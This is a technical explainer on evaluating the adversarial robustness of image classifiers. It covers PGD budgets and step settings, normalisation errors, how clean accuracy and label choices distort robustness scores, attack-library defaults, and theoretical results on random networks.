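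MNIST can have a budget almost ten times as large as CIFAR-10's partly because most of its pixel values are close to 0 (black background) or 1 (white ink). After a change of 0.3, a black pixel is at most 0.3 and a white one at least 0.7, so the digit is still legible. Photographs have many intermediate shades, and a change of 0.3 could wipe out much of what distinguishes one object from another.

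An L2 budget can also be too large. Mądry and colleagues note that some MNIST images altered by an L2 distance of 4.5 could confuse a person, in which case the classifier's answer isn't clearly a mistake.

### The largest budget a linear classifier can withstand

For a classifier with two classes whose margin is a weighted sum, simple arithmetic gives the exact budget at which an image fails. Write the margin as:

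margin(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where the w's are the weights and b is a constant. As in an FGSM step, the attacker does best to move every value by the full ε against the sign of its weight, which takes ε times the weight's absolute value off each term. The lowest margin within the budget is therefore:

margin(x) − ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The image survives if this is still positive, which means that:

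margin(x) ÷ (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) > ε

The left-hand side is the L∞ distance from the image to the decision boundary, where the two classes tie. For the invented three-pixel classifier from the section on PGD, with its margin of 0.30 and weights of 2, −3 and 1, it is the 0.05 found there. (The rule ignores the limits of the pixel scale. A value that is already 0 can't go lower, so an image with such values may survive a slightly larger budget.)

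For an L2 budget, the divisor is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. That makes the distance 0.30 ÷ √14, or about 0.080.

Multiplying all the weights and the constant by 10 makes both the margin and the divisor ten times as large, so the distance stays the same while the classifier's confidence rises. If the margin is the difference between two logits, a margin of 0.30 gives the true class a probability of 57%, and a margin of 3.0 gives it 95%. Exactly the same change to the picture fools both classifiers, even though the second is much more confident.

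A large margin therefore doesn't show that a classifier is robust unless we also know how quickly the margin can fall. For example, a hypothetical classifier with a margin of 3 and absolute weights that add up to 100 fails at a budget of 0.03, while one with a margin of only 0.3 and absolute weights that add up to 5 withstands any budget below 0.06.

In a deep network, the input gradient of the margin takes the place of the weights. Dividing the margin by the sum of the gradient's absolute values estimates the distance to the decision boundary, but the estimate is good only if the gradient stays roughly the same all the way there.

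### From one image to a whole test set

Every test image has a distance to the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong. That distance is zero if the classifier already gets the test image wrong. True robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test images whose distance is greater than ε. If a researcher repeats the attack with increasing budgets, the fall in accuracy shows how these distances are distributed.

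Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) ran such a sweep on MNIST in *Evasion Attacks*. They trained a small convolutional network for two passes through the data, without defences, and attacked all 10,000 test images. PGD took 20 steps of 0.01 from a random start. The last column of the table shows how much accuracy under PGD fell from the row above.

| Budget | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Further images lost to PGD |
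| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00 | 98.63% | 98.63% | – |
| 0.02 | 97.67% | 97.58% | 1.05% |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 3.68% |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 18.76% |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 42.67% |
| 0.20 | 27.89% | 6.02% | 26.45% |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 5.61% |

The curve is nearly flat at first because few images lie very close to the boundary. It is steepest between 0.10 and 0.15, where about 43% of the images fail, then levels off because hardly any images are still classified correctly. Linear interpolation between the two middle budgets puts the median distance at about 0.13.

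The choice of random starting points made almost no difference to accuracy. Hummel and colleagues repeated the attack at 0.15 with five different sets, and accuracy stayed between 32.36% and 32.54%.

At a budget of 0.02, PGD changes almost none of this network's correct answers, so someone who tested only at that budget might call the network robust. At 0.30, PGD changes nearly all of them, and the network looks defenceless. Neither test is much use for comparing the network with others, because nearly every image gives the same result. The same budget can also have very different effects on different data sets. At 0.1, PGD changed all the correct answers of the Fashion-MNIST network that Durgule attacked, but only a quarter of this network's.

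The distances in the last column are estimates that may be too long but never too short. If PGD fails on an image at 0.10 and succeeds at 0.15, it may have missed an adversarial image at 0.09.

### Adversarial images near the edge of the ball

Counting the adversarial examples PGD misses requires a method that always finds one if it exists. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) presents such a method for networks made of ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If we know which units are "on" and which are "off", the network is just a weighted sum, and finding its lowest margin is easy. The problem is hard because there are so many on-off combinations.

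Their program first works out which units can't switch anywhere inside the ball. In one MNIST network with 4,804 units, that left an average of about 121 undecided. It then gives each remaining unit a variable that is either 0 or 1 and passes the problem to a standard solver, which can rule out large groups of combinations at once. Given enough time, the solver either finds an adversarial image or proves that none exists. This took about 3.5 seconds per image for this network, and the method worked on networks with up to about 107,000 units.

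The table compares the exact results with PGD's. Each row is a separate MNIST network with the same design, trained to withstand that row's budget. The last column shows how often PGD failed to find an adversarial image for a correctly labelled image that had one within the budget.

| Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
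| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 43% |

PGD overstated the robust accuracy of the network tested at a budget of 0.4 by almost 10 percentage points. That network was also the least accurate of the four, so we can't tell from the table whether PGD missed more adversarial examples because of the larger budget or because of something else about the network.

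Tjeng and colleagues then sorted the vulnerable images by their exact distance to the nearest adversarial image and ran PGD on each from a single random start. PGD was very successful when that distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε, the radius of the ball.

They attribute this to the starting point. A run succeeds only if it starts at a point from which its steps lead to an adversarial image. If the nearest adversarial image is close to the original picture, such images probably fill a large part of the ball, so many starting points lead to one. They may fill only a very small part if the nearest is close to the edge of the ball.

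PGD can succeed even when very few of the permitted images fool the classifier. In the invented three-pixel classifier, with the decision boundary at a distance of 0.05 and a budget of 0.06, only 1 in 288 of them do. PGD still finds one from any starting point if it has enough steps, because the gradient everywhere in the ball points towards the corner that contains them. They become hard to find when the gradient in the rest of the ball leads PGD away from them.

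Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network so that its adversarial images lie just inside the edge. The network would do well against PGD but remain vulnerable within the budget it was tested on.

PGD did not always miss so much. One of their CIFAR-10 networks had only 27.07% clean accuracy, and PGD with a budget of 8/255 lowered it to 23.48%. The exact method put true robust accuracy between 22.40% and 22.71%, so PGD had missed about one percentage point at most. Accuracy fell so little because the network, which its developers had trained for provable robustness, withstood every perturbation within the budget on most of the few images it could classify correctly. Without the exact result, it would have been reasonable to suspect that the attack had failed.

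### A budget that shrinks by accident

An attack can also use a smaller budget than intended. Most image networks work better if each colour value is first normalised by subtracting that colour's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values vary. For red values in CIFAR-10, the average is about 0.491 and the standard deviation is about 0.247.

Suppose a programmer normalises the images and then runs PGD on the result with ε = 8/255. Dividing by 0.247 has stretched the scale by a factor of about four, so a change of 8/255 on the stretched scale corresponds to a much smaller change in the actual picture:

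8/255 × 0.247 ≈ 2/255

The attack has a quarter of the intended budget, so the measured robust accuracy is too high. A sweep by Hummel and colleagues gives an idea of how large the error could be. Under attack, their network classified 6.02% of the images correctly at a budget of 0.20, but 93.90% at 0.05.

To allow a true 8/255 on the normalised scale, the programmer would have to divide the budget by each colour's standard deviation, which gives about 0.127 for red and slightly different limits for the other two colours. The step size needs the same correction, and the valid range must be normalised too, which for red makes it about −1.99 to 2.06. Clipping normalised values to the range from 0 to 1 would instead make the attack look stronger than it is, because it would turn every darker-than-average value into the average and damage the picture far beyond the budget.

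It is safer to make normalisation the first operation inside the model, as Croce and colleagues do in the sample code for RobustBench. PGD then works on ordinary pixel values, and the gradient calculation accounts for the scaling. Their example also prints the largest change to any value after the attack, which is 0.03137 and matches the budget of 8/255. With the normalisation mistake, the same check on the original pixel scale would have shown about 0.008.

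### Steps that cannot cross the ball

The other common mistake is to give PGD too few steps, or steps that are too short, for the budget. Each step moves a value by at most α, so K steps can move it by at most K × α. If the attack starts at the original picture and K × α is less than ε, it can't reach the edge of the ball, and its real budget is K × α.

With a random start, a value may have to travel as far as 2ε, from −ε to +ε. If starting points are spread evenly over that range, K steps of size α are enough to reach the needed edge from a fraction Kα/(2ε) of them, or from all of them if Kα exceeds 2ε.

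Hummel and colleagues used 20 steps of 0.01 at every budget, so no input value could move more than 0.20. The table applies the formula to their sweep and to the settings Mądry and colleagues used.

| Attack | Budget | Farthest travel | Width of the ball | Starts that can reach the far edge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hummel and colleagues, MNIST | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Hummel and colleagues, MNIST | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 67% |
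| Hummel and colleagues, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Hummel and colleagues, MNIST | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 33% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST, 40 steps | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 67% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 7 steps | 8/255 | 14/255 | 16/255 | 88% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 20 steps | 8/255 | 40/255 | 16/255 | 100% |

At a budget of 0.30, only a third of the starting points in the 2026 sweep allowed a pixel value to reach the edge of the budget in the useful direction. If the gradient kept the same signs throughout and the pixel scale had no limits, the average value would end up only 0.17 from the original in that direction.

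This did little harm at 0.30, because most of the network's images fail at much smaller perturbations and accuracy had already fallen to 0.41%. The results at 0.15 and 0.20 are less reliable, and a longer attack would probably push accuracy below the reported 32.47% and 6.02%. On an adversarially trained network, the images that fool it may lie near the edge of the epsilon budget, so the same settings could seriously inflate its score. Short travel may also explain part of what Mądry and colleagues saw on MNIST, where going from 40 steps to 100 lowered their robust network's accuracy by a further 1.4 percentage points.

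Printing the largest change won't reveal this mistake. With a random start, some values begin close to the edge, so the largest change is about ε even if most values never get near it. Counting the values that end at the edge is more useful, as is rerunning the attack with several times as many steps.

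## How does low clean accuracy distort the score?

A weak classifier has few correct answers for an attack to change, so PGD may barely lower its accuracy even if those answers are easy to change. The score a researcher reports determines whether the result looks like a success for the attacker or for the classifier.

### Four scores from one attack

Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and PGD turns 200 of those 800 wrong (invented numbers). Its clean accuracy is 80%. A researcher could describe the effect of the attack in four ways:

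| Score | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust accuracy | 600 of 1,000 | 60% |
| Error under attack | 400 of 1,000 | 40% |
| Drop in accuracy | 80% − 60% | 20 points |
| Conditional success rate | 200 of 800 | 25% |

Papers may use "attack success rate" to mean either the error under attack or the conditional success rate, so it is worth checking which images are in the denominator.

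The scores are closely related. Write C for clean accuracy and S for the conditional success rate. The attack leaves a share 1 − S of the correct answers standing, so:

robust accuracy = C × (1 − S)

drop in accuracy = C × S

error under attack = (1 − C) + C × S

If S stays at 25%, the drop is 20 points for a classifier with 80% clean accuracy but only 5 points for one with 20%. The drop can't exceed the clean accuracy, C, and the error under attack is at least 1 − C even if the attack does nothing.

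Readers can also use the first equation to calculate S from published figures, since S = 1 − robust accuracy ÷ C. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench falls from 93.68% clean accuracy to 73.71% robust accuracy under an L∞ budget of 8/255, so S is about 21%. The leading CIFAR-100 model falls from 75.22% to 42.66% under the same budget, so S is about 43%. Its robust accuracy is 31 points lower than the CIFAR-10 model's. If its S were also 21%, its robust accuracy would still be only about 59%, so nearly half of the gap comes from its lower clean accuracy.

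### Two models with the same robust accuracy

Two hypothetical models show how much the scores can differ. Out of 1,000 images, model A classifies 950 correctly, and PGD makes it misclassify 570 of those. Model B classifies only 400 correctly, and PGD makes it misclassify 20 of those.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 40% |
| Conditional success rate | 60% | 5% |
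| Drop in accuracy | 57 points | 2 points |
| Robust accuracy | 38% | 38% |
| Error under attack | 62% | 62% |

Both models get 380 images right under attack. Judged only by the drop in accuracy, B would seem far more robust than A, but B started at 40% and so could not have lost 57 points.

Looking only at the error under attack leads to the opposite mistake, because it makes the attack on B look strong. B gets 62% of the attacked images wrong, but it got 60% wrong before the attack. PGD caused 20 of B's 620 errors (about 3%) and 570 of A's 620 (about 92%). Carlini and colleagues list reporting clean accuracy among the basic requirements that, if neglected, can invalidate a claim of robustness.

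Model A is more useful than model B. If a share p of the images come from an attacker, A's accuracy is 95 − 57p per cent and B's is 40 − 2p per cent, so the two are equal only when every image comes from an attacker. Carlini and colleagues add that where attacks are rare and errors under attack do little harm, a defence may not be worth any loss of clean accuracy.

B's low conditional success rate means that PGD changed few of the answers B got right, but it doesn't show that B is harder to fool than A, because the two rates are measured on different images. B's 400 correct images are probably the easy ones. Suppose A also labels all 400 correctly, and its 570 losses to PGD are 20 of those images and all 550 of the others it labels correctly. Both models would then have a 5% rate on the shared images, and A's higher overall rate of 60% would come from harder images that B gets wrong even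 without an attack. But A could instead have lost all 400 shared images and 170 of the others. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to compare the models on the images that both label correctly.

### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the paper that introduced TRADES, split a classifier's errors in a similar way. The natural error is the share of unmodified images that the classifier gets wrong, which is 1 − C. The boundary error is the share of all images that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. The robust error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong under at least one permitted change. An image with a robust error was either wrong from the start or close enough to the boundary to be pushed across, so:

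robust error = natural error + boundary error

If an attack found every adversarial image, the drop in accuracy would equal the boundary error. A real attack can miss some, so the drop is only a lower bound on the boundary error. The natural error doesn't depend on the attack. Model A has a natural error of 5% and a boundary error somewhere between 57% and 95%, while Model B has a natural error of 60% and a boundary error somewhere between 2% and 40%.

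A small boundary error is easy to achieve if accuracy doesn't matter. Zhang and colleagues show this with an artificial task whose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. They divide that range into intervals of width ε, with true labels that alternate between "negative" and "positive". They then consider two classifiers, one that labels every interval correctly and one that always answers "positive".

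| Error | Labels every stripe correctly | Always answers "positive" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural error | 0% | 50% |
| Boundary error | 100% | 0% |
| Robust error | 100% | 50% |

An attacker can always move an input into the next stripe, so the accurate classifier gets every input wrong under attack. The other classifier gives every input the same label, so the attack doesn't lower its accuracy. It is right half the time because half the stripes are positive.

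The task is deliberately unfair to the accurate classifier. Moving the input into the next stripe also changes its true label, so the budget is too large for a sensible test. But the task shows what could happen to someone who chose models only by how much their accuracy drops under attack. The TRADES training method has a setting that balances accuracy against robustness, and Zhang and colleagues note that on this task one extreme of the setting leads to the accurate classifier and the other to the constant one.

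### A medical study in which the ranking reverses

The choice of score also changes the ranking of some real models. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, tested networks on three kinds of medical image. One was OCT scans, which are cross-section images of the retina made with light. The networks sorted these scans into four classes, three for signs of disease and one for normal eyes. The networks were ResNets, a common design, and the number in each name is the number of layers.

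The table gives the accuracies that Rodriguez and colleagues report for adversarially trained networks at a budget they write as 4. The last two columns are calculated from these accuracies. The relative drop is the drop divided by the clean accuracy.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Drop in points | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-8 | 78.12% | 47.28% | 30.84 | 39.5% |
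| ResNet-20 | 71.01% | 62.56% | 8.45 | 11.9% |
| ResNet-32 | 62.77% | 57.06% | 5.71 | 9.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 88.67% | 67.95% | 20.72 | 23.4% |

ResNet-32 looks the most robust because its accuracy fell the least, in both absolute and relative terms, but it was also the least accurate network before the attack. ResNet-50 lost more than three times as many points, yet its accuracy under attack was still almost 11 points higher. Ranked by accuracy under PGD, ResNet-50 is first, ResNet-20 second, ResNet-32 third and ResNet-8 last. Ranking by relative drop instead swaps ResNet-50 and ResNet-32.

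Rodriguez and colleagues attribute ResNet-50's robustness on these scans to its high clean accuracy. They conclude that among adversarially trained networks, the one with the highest clean accuracy will probably be the most robust. If robustness means accuracy under attack, this is partly arithmetic, because accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the relative drop. ResNet-50's relative drop was more than twice ResNet-32's, so its correct answers were not harder to change.

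The same study has exceptions to this pattern. ResNet-8 had the second-highest clean accuracy on the OCT scans and the lowest accuracy under PGD. On images of skin lesions, all four networks had clean accuracies between 88.02% and 89.64%, and the most accurate of them, ResNet-50, ranked third under attack. Because these clean accuracies were so close, the drop, the relative drop and the accuracy under PGD all gave the same ranking. Rodriguez and colleagues largely avoided the problem in their main comparison, of networks without adversarial training, by using models with similar clean accuracies.

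Later work still ranks medical networks by their performance under attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, a benchmark on skin images, reports that hybrid designs did over 25% better under attack than designs meant for mobile devices. Readers need the clean accuracies of both groups to interpret that gap.

The attack settings in the 2022 study limit what the OCT figures can show. The budget of 4 probably means 4/255, because the study gives its training budgets in 255ths and scales pixel values from 0 to 1. PGD took 20 steps, each a tenth of the budget, which is just enough to cross the ball from one side to the other. Rodriguez and colleagues attacked 600 scans, about 150 per class. In a single run on that many scans, chance could move each accuracy by about four points either way. That is too little to explain the gap between ResNet-50 and ResNet-32, but the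 5.5-point gap between ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 is less certain.

A bigger limitation is that the attack targeted the class to which each network assigned the lowest probability, so an untargeted attack would probably have lowered all four accuracies further.

The relative drop may also understate the conditional success rate because of the choice of target. If a network already gets a scan wrong, the least likely class can be the true one, and the attack then pushes the network toward the correct answer. Each scan corrected this way offsets one that the attack turned from right to wrong. This could affect ResNet-32 more, because it started with 37% of its answers wrong, compared with 11% for ResNet-50. But if PGD corrected the same share of initial mistakes for both networks, that share would have to exceed about 31% for ResNet-32 to have the higher conditional success rate. This seems unlikely,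 because a network that makes a mistake often ranks the true class second rather than last.

### When the attack pushes away from the wrong label

Untargeted PGD raises the loss for a label that the program supplies. A robustness test should use the true label, but some programs use the classifier's predicted label instead. This makes no difference when the classifier is right, because the two labels are the same. When the classifier is wrong, however, the attack pushes the image away from the wrong class, and the classifier may end up giving the right answer.

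For example, the Stanford cat image is misclassified, with logits of 3.2 for "cat" and 5.1 and −1.7 for the other classes. An attack on the true label is meant to make "cat" even less likely. An attack on the predicted label is meant to make the leading wrong class less likely, which can correct the error because "cat" has the second-highest logit. If the logits became 4.3 for "cat" and 4.2 and −1.7 for the others (invented numbers), the classifier would correctly classify the image as "cat".

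Enough corrections can hide an attack's successes completely. Suppose a classifier labels 400 of 1,000 images correctly, and a program attacks the predicted labels (invented numbers):

| | Right after the attack | Wrong after the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right before the attack | 280 | 120 |
| Wrong before the attack | 120 | 480 |

The classifier labels 400 of 1,000 images correctly before the attack. PGD makes 120 of those 400 wrong, a conditional success rate of 30%, but it also makes 120 misclassified images correct. Accuracy therefore stays at 40%, which makes the classifier appear perfectly robust. Its robust accuracy is 28%, because the 120 corrected images still count as wrong.

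If G is the share of initially wrong images that the attack corrects, the accuracy that the program prints is:

measured accuracy = C × (1 − S) + (1 − C) × G

In this example, G is 20%, and the sum is 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.40. The last term matters most for weak classifiers, because they have the most mistakes to correct. With the same G, a classifier with 95% clean accuracy would gain only 1 point from this term. One with 10% clean accuracy would gain 18 points, so its accuracy would rise from 10% to 25% even though the attack had broken 30% of its correct answers. If accuracy rises under attack, the labels are worth checking.

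A targeted attack can have the same effect. In the 2022 medical study, the chest X-rays and the skin images each had only two classes, so the target, the least likely class, was always the one the network did not choose. When the network got an image wrong, the target was therefore the true class. On the chest X-rays, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 89.90% to 61.11%. If PGD changed wrong answers as often as right ones, it changed about 36% of each. About 3.6 points of the 61.11% would then be corrected mistakes, and the robust accuracy would be about 57.5%.

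*Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2019) counts any changed answer as a success in its formula for an untargeted attack. Under that formula, the 120 corrected images in the table would count as successes, as would any image that moved from one wrong class to another. This made little difference in the paper's own tests, where PGD with a budget of 16/255 reduced the accuracy of three ImageNet networks to nearly zero, from clean accuracies between 73% and 76%.

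Li and colleagues tested their defence on all 50,000 validation images and also on 1,000 that the network had labelled correctly. A network's clean accuracy is always 100% on images chosen because it labelled them correctly, so its accuracy under attack on those images is 1 − S. Model A would score 40% on such a set and model B 95%, although both have a robust accuracy of 38% on the full test set.

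Researchers can avoid these labelling problems by saving the prediction for each image before and after the attack, and counting an image as robust only if both are right. They can also attack only the images that the classifier gets right, provided they divide by the full number of test images to get robust accuracy. Either way, it doesn't matter whether the program attacks the true label or the predicted one, because the two are the same for every image that can count as robust.

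### Which labels the attack libraries use

According to its documentation, the PGD attack in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used library, uses the model's predictions unless the user supplies true labels, to avoid "label leaking". In adversarial training with one-step attacks, the change to the image can depend on the true label so regularly that the network learns to infer the label from the change. That concern applies to training, but a user who keeps the default when testing can run into the problem described above.

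Some training methods also rely on the model's own answers by design. The robustness term in TRADES compares the network's output on an altered image with its output on the original, without using the true label. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) criticizes this term for pulling the two outputs together even when the original answer was wrong. The paper notes that a later method, MART, treats correctly classified and misclassified images separately.

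The older TensorFlow version of CleverHans also attacks the predicted label if the user supplies neither a true label nor a target. Torchattacks requires the user to supply labels but can't check whether they are the true ones, so passing in the model's predictions gives the same result as the other two defaults. Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, from an older version's documentation, also lists the class labels as an input.

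The default settings differ as well:

| Library | Label if the user supplies none | Budget | Step size | Steps | Random start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | predicted | 0.3 | 0.1 | 100 | no |
| CleverHans | predicted | 0.3 | 0.05 | 10 | yes |
| Torchattacks | none (labels required) | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | yes |

The default budget of 0.3 suits MNIST but not CIFAR-10. With the CleverHans defaults, the attack can also move a pixel value by at most 0.5, while the ball is 0.6 wide.

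All three attack every image the user passes in, including those the classifier already gets wrong, so it is up to the user to exclude these from the conditional success rate. Even with true labels, an attack may make the classifier get a few of these images right. For example, Torchattacks returns the last image of the run, which the random start or an overshooting step could have left on the correct side of the boundary.

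For targeted attacks, the user has to choose the targets with the same care. HEART's *How to Simulate White Box Attacks*, a tutorial for an IBM library that runs attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, sets the target to "oil tanker" for all ten of its images. If one of the images showed an oil tanker, the attack would push the classifier towards the correct answer.

### How many correct images are enough?

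A low clean accuracy also makes the conditional success rate less precise, because fewer images are left to calculate it from. In an invented example, a classifier gets 12 of 100 images right, and PGD then makes it misclassify 3 of those 12. The conditional success rate is 25%, but the 95% Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small counts, runs from roughly 9% to 53%. On another 100 images from the same source, the measured rate could easily be half or twice as high.

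If PGD had failed on all 12 images, the interval would still extend to about 24%, so a classifier with a reported attack success rate of zero could lose nearly a quarter of its correct answers to the same attack.

The robust accuracy in this example is 9%, with an interval of about 5% to 16%. This interval is much narrower in percentage points because it is based on all 100 images. But robust accuracy is a poor measure of how easily the attack changes correct answers here, because most of the 91 errors were there before the attack.

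Estimating a conditional success rate of around 25% to within about 5 points either way takes about 290 correctly classified images. A classifier with 95% clean accuracy would provide them from about 300 test images, while one with 12% would need about 2,400. With all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the 12% classifier would provide 1,200 correct ones, and the interval around 25% would shrink to between 22.6% and 27.5%.

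Tutorials often use small samples so that they run quickly. In the HEART tutorial's first attack, the classifier labels eight of the ten images correctly, and PGD makes it misclassify all eight. The conditional success rate is 100%, with an interval from about 68% to 100%. A high rate is expected because the budget is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than six times the usual ImageNet budget.

Larger samples give much steadier figures. HEART's *Projected Gradient Descent*, a guide to the attack, lists results for the same model on 1,000 and 10,000 images. The attack reduced accuracy from a clean 81.39% to 46.6% on the smaller sample, and from 81.28% to 46.3% on the larger one.

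A larger sample cannot correct for a weak attack. The confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which images the researcher tested, so if PGD misses adversarial images, the true share of correctly classified images that are vulnerable can lie above the whole interval.

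## Is a poorly trained classifier harder to fool?

Clean accuracy doesn't determine how easily an attack can change a classifier's correct answers. Two classifiers that each label 10% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly can have conditional success rates of 0% and nearly 100%. A collapsed classifier gives the same answer for every image, so no attack can fool it, but a network whose weights are still random is easy to fool. An underfit classifier, which has learned something but is well below the accuracy the task allows, may be just as easy to fool as a well-trained one, or somewhat harder.

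The estimate of an image's distance to the decision boundary, introduced with the epsilon budget, helps to explain these differences:

distance to the boundary ≈ margin ÷ size of the margin's input gradient

Poor training can leave the margin small, which brings the boundary closer, or the gradient small, which moves it further away.

### A classifier that always gives the same answer

The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images in each of its 10 classes. A classifier that always predicts "cat" gets the 1,000 cats right, and PGD can't change any of those predictions. Clean accuracy and robust accuracy are both 10%, and the conditional success rate is 0%. No adversarial images exist at any budget, so the attack hasn't missed any.

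Training against PGD can produce a classifier like this. Mądry and colleagues trained a series of convolutional networks on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, each twice the size of the last. The smallest had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a hidden layer of 64 units. When trained against PGD, small networks ended up giving every image the same label, although ordinary training could have made them accurate.

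A network that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of about 2.3 on every image, and an attacker can't raise it. Suppose a small network could instead label nearly every clean image correctly, but PGD could always push the true digit's probability down to 1%. Its loss under attack would be 4.6. Adversarial training minimises the loss under attack, so it pushes the network towards equal probabilities unless the network is large enough to get that loss below 2.3.

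The best constant output gives each digit a probability equal to its share of the training images. MNIST has 6,742 training images of a 1 and 6,265 of a 7, the next most common digit, so the classifier would always predict 1, by a margin of log(6,742 ÷ 6,265), or about 0.07. That margin is tiny, but the output doesn't depend on the pixels, so the gradient is zero and no change to the image can reduce the margin.

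An untrained network can also collapse if it is deep enough. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) studies networks with random weights and a single output, whose sign is the label. It proves that if such a network is very deep and its layers are suitably wide, there is at least a 90% chance that its output is almost the same for all inputs of the same length. Each layer makes different inputs more alike. By a formula in the paper, a wide random layer reduces a right angle between two inputs to about 71 degrees, a second layer reduces it to 60 and a third to 53. The theorem requires at least as many layers as the cube of the number of input values, which for CIFAR-10 would be about 29 billion, far more than real networks have.

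A network can give every test image the same label without having collapsed. Pixel values are never negative, so even unrelated photographs are similar as lists of numbers, and an untrained network may give them all the same label. A small, well-chosen change to one of them can still change the label the network gives it.

### Untrained networks are easy to fool

Several theorems show that most random networks with two classes and a single output have adversarial examples close to any given input. If the input has d values, the L2 distance is at most about the input's L2 norm divided by √d, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

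In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Daniely and Schacham proved this for fully connected ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They also proved that gradient descent with small enough steps finds the adversarial example.

*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that one step is enough to fool a random two-layer network. The proof requires a hidden layer somewhat wider than the input if the network uses ReLUs, but the layer can be narrower if the activation functions (the functions that units apply to their inputs) are smooth. In both cases, the layer's width must not grow exponentially with the number of input values. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that the change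 needed to fool a two-layer network shrinks to zero, relative to the input, as the network grows.

Bartlett and colleagues extended the one-step result to deeper ReLU networks, as long as the depth is fixed and no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, extended it to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. Their proof requires a fixed depth, layers that don't widen too much from one to the next, and a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU. They conjecture that the result holds for ReLU too.

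Bubeck and colleagues explain the result by comparing the size of a random network's output with the size of its gradient. If each of an input's d values is about 1 in size, the input's length is about √d, while the output and the length of the gradient are both about 1. The gradient also stays nearly constant over distances much shorter than √d, so the network behaves almost like a weighted sum near the input. Moving the input a distance of about 1 along the gradient, in the direction that pushes the output toward zero, is therefore enough to change the output's sign. For d = 3,072, that distance is less than 2% of the input's length.

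They also tested 10,000 combinations of random network weights and random inputs. When a network with one hidden layer had more than 50 input values and more than 50 hidden units, one gradient step of the right size changed the label every time. Networks with up to six hidden layers gave the same result, although the deeper ones needed more input values and hidden units.

Dividing an image's length by √d gives the root mean square of its pixel values. If that is 0.5 (an invented but realistic figure), the theorems put the boundary at an L2 distance of roughly 0.5 times an unknown constant. The usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is also 0.5.

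The distances can be calculated for a random weighted sum. If the weights are scaled so that the weight vector has a length of about 1, the output on this image is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the weights' absolute values add up to about 44.

| Norm | Median distance to the boundary | Usual CIFAR-10 budget | Share of images that survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
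| L2 | 0.34 | 0.5 | 32% |
| L∞ | 0.0076, or about 2/255 | 8/255 | 0.6% |

This calculation ignores the limits on pixel values. Random ReLU networks should give similar results as long as their gradients stay nearly constant around the image. Under the L∞ budget, the attack would change more than 99% of the network's predictions, including those that were right by chance. Such a network and a collapsed classifier have the same clean accuracy, about 50% if the two classes are balanced, but the network's robust accuracy is below 1%.

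### A robustness guarantee for random networks

*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2021) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The paper proves that in a random network with infinitely wide hidden layers, the boundary is probably *at least* a certain distance from any given input. The proof covers almost any mix of the usual layers, including convolutional ones.

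The two sets of results are compatible because the theorems on adversarial examples show that the distance is at most about the input's length divided by √d, while De Palma and colleagues show that it is at least about that, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The results also need not apply to exactly the same networks, since the proofs for ReLU networks exclude extremely wide layers.

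The guaranteed distance is also very small. For the image in the worked example, the paper's formula guarantees with 90% probability that no boundary lies within an L2 distance of about 0.0004, which is more than a thousand times smaller than the usual budget of 0.5. De Palma and colleagues note that their constants are not tight. For the random weighted sum, the boundary is more than about 0.06 away in 90% of cases, but that distance is still far below the budget.

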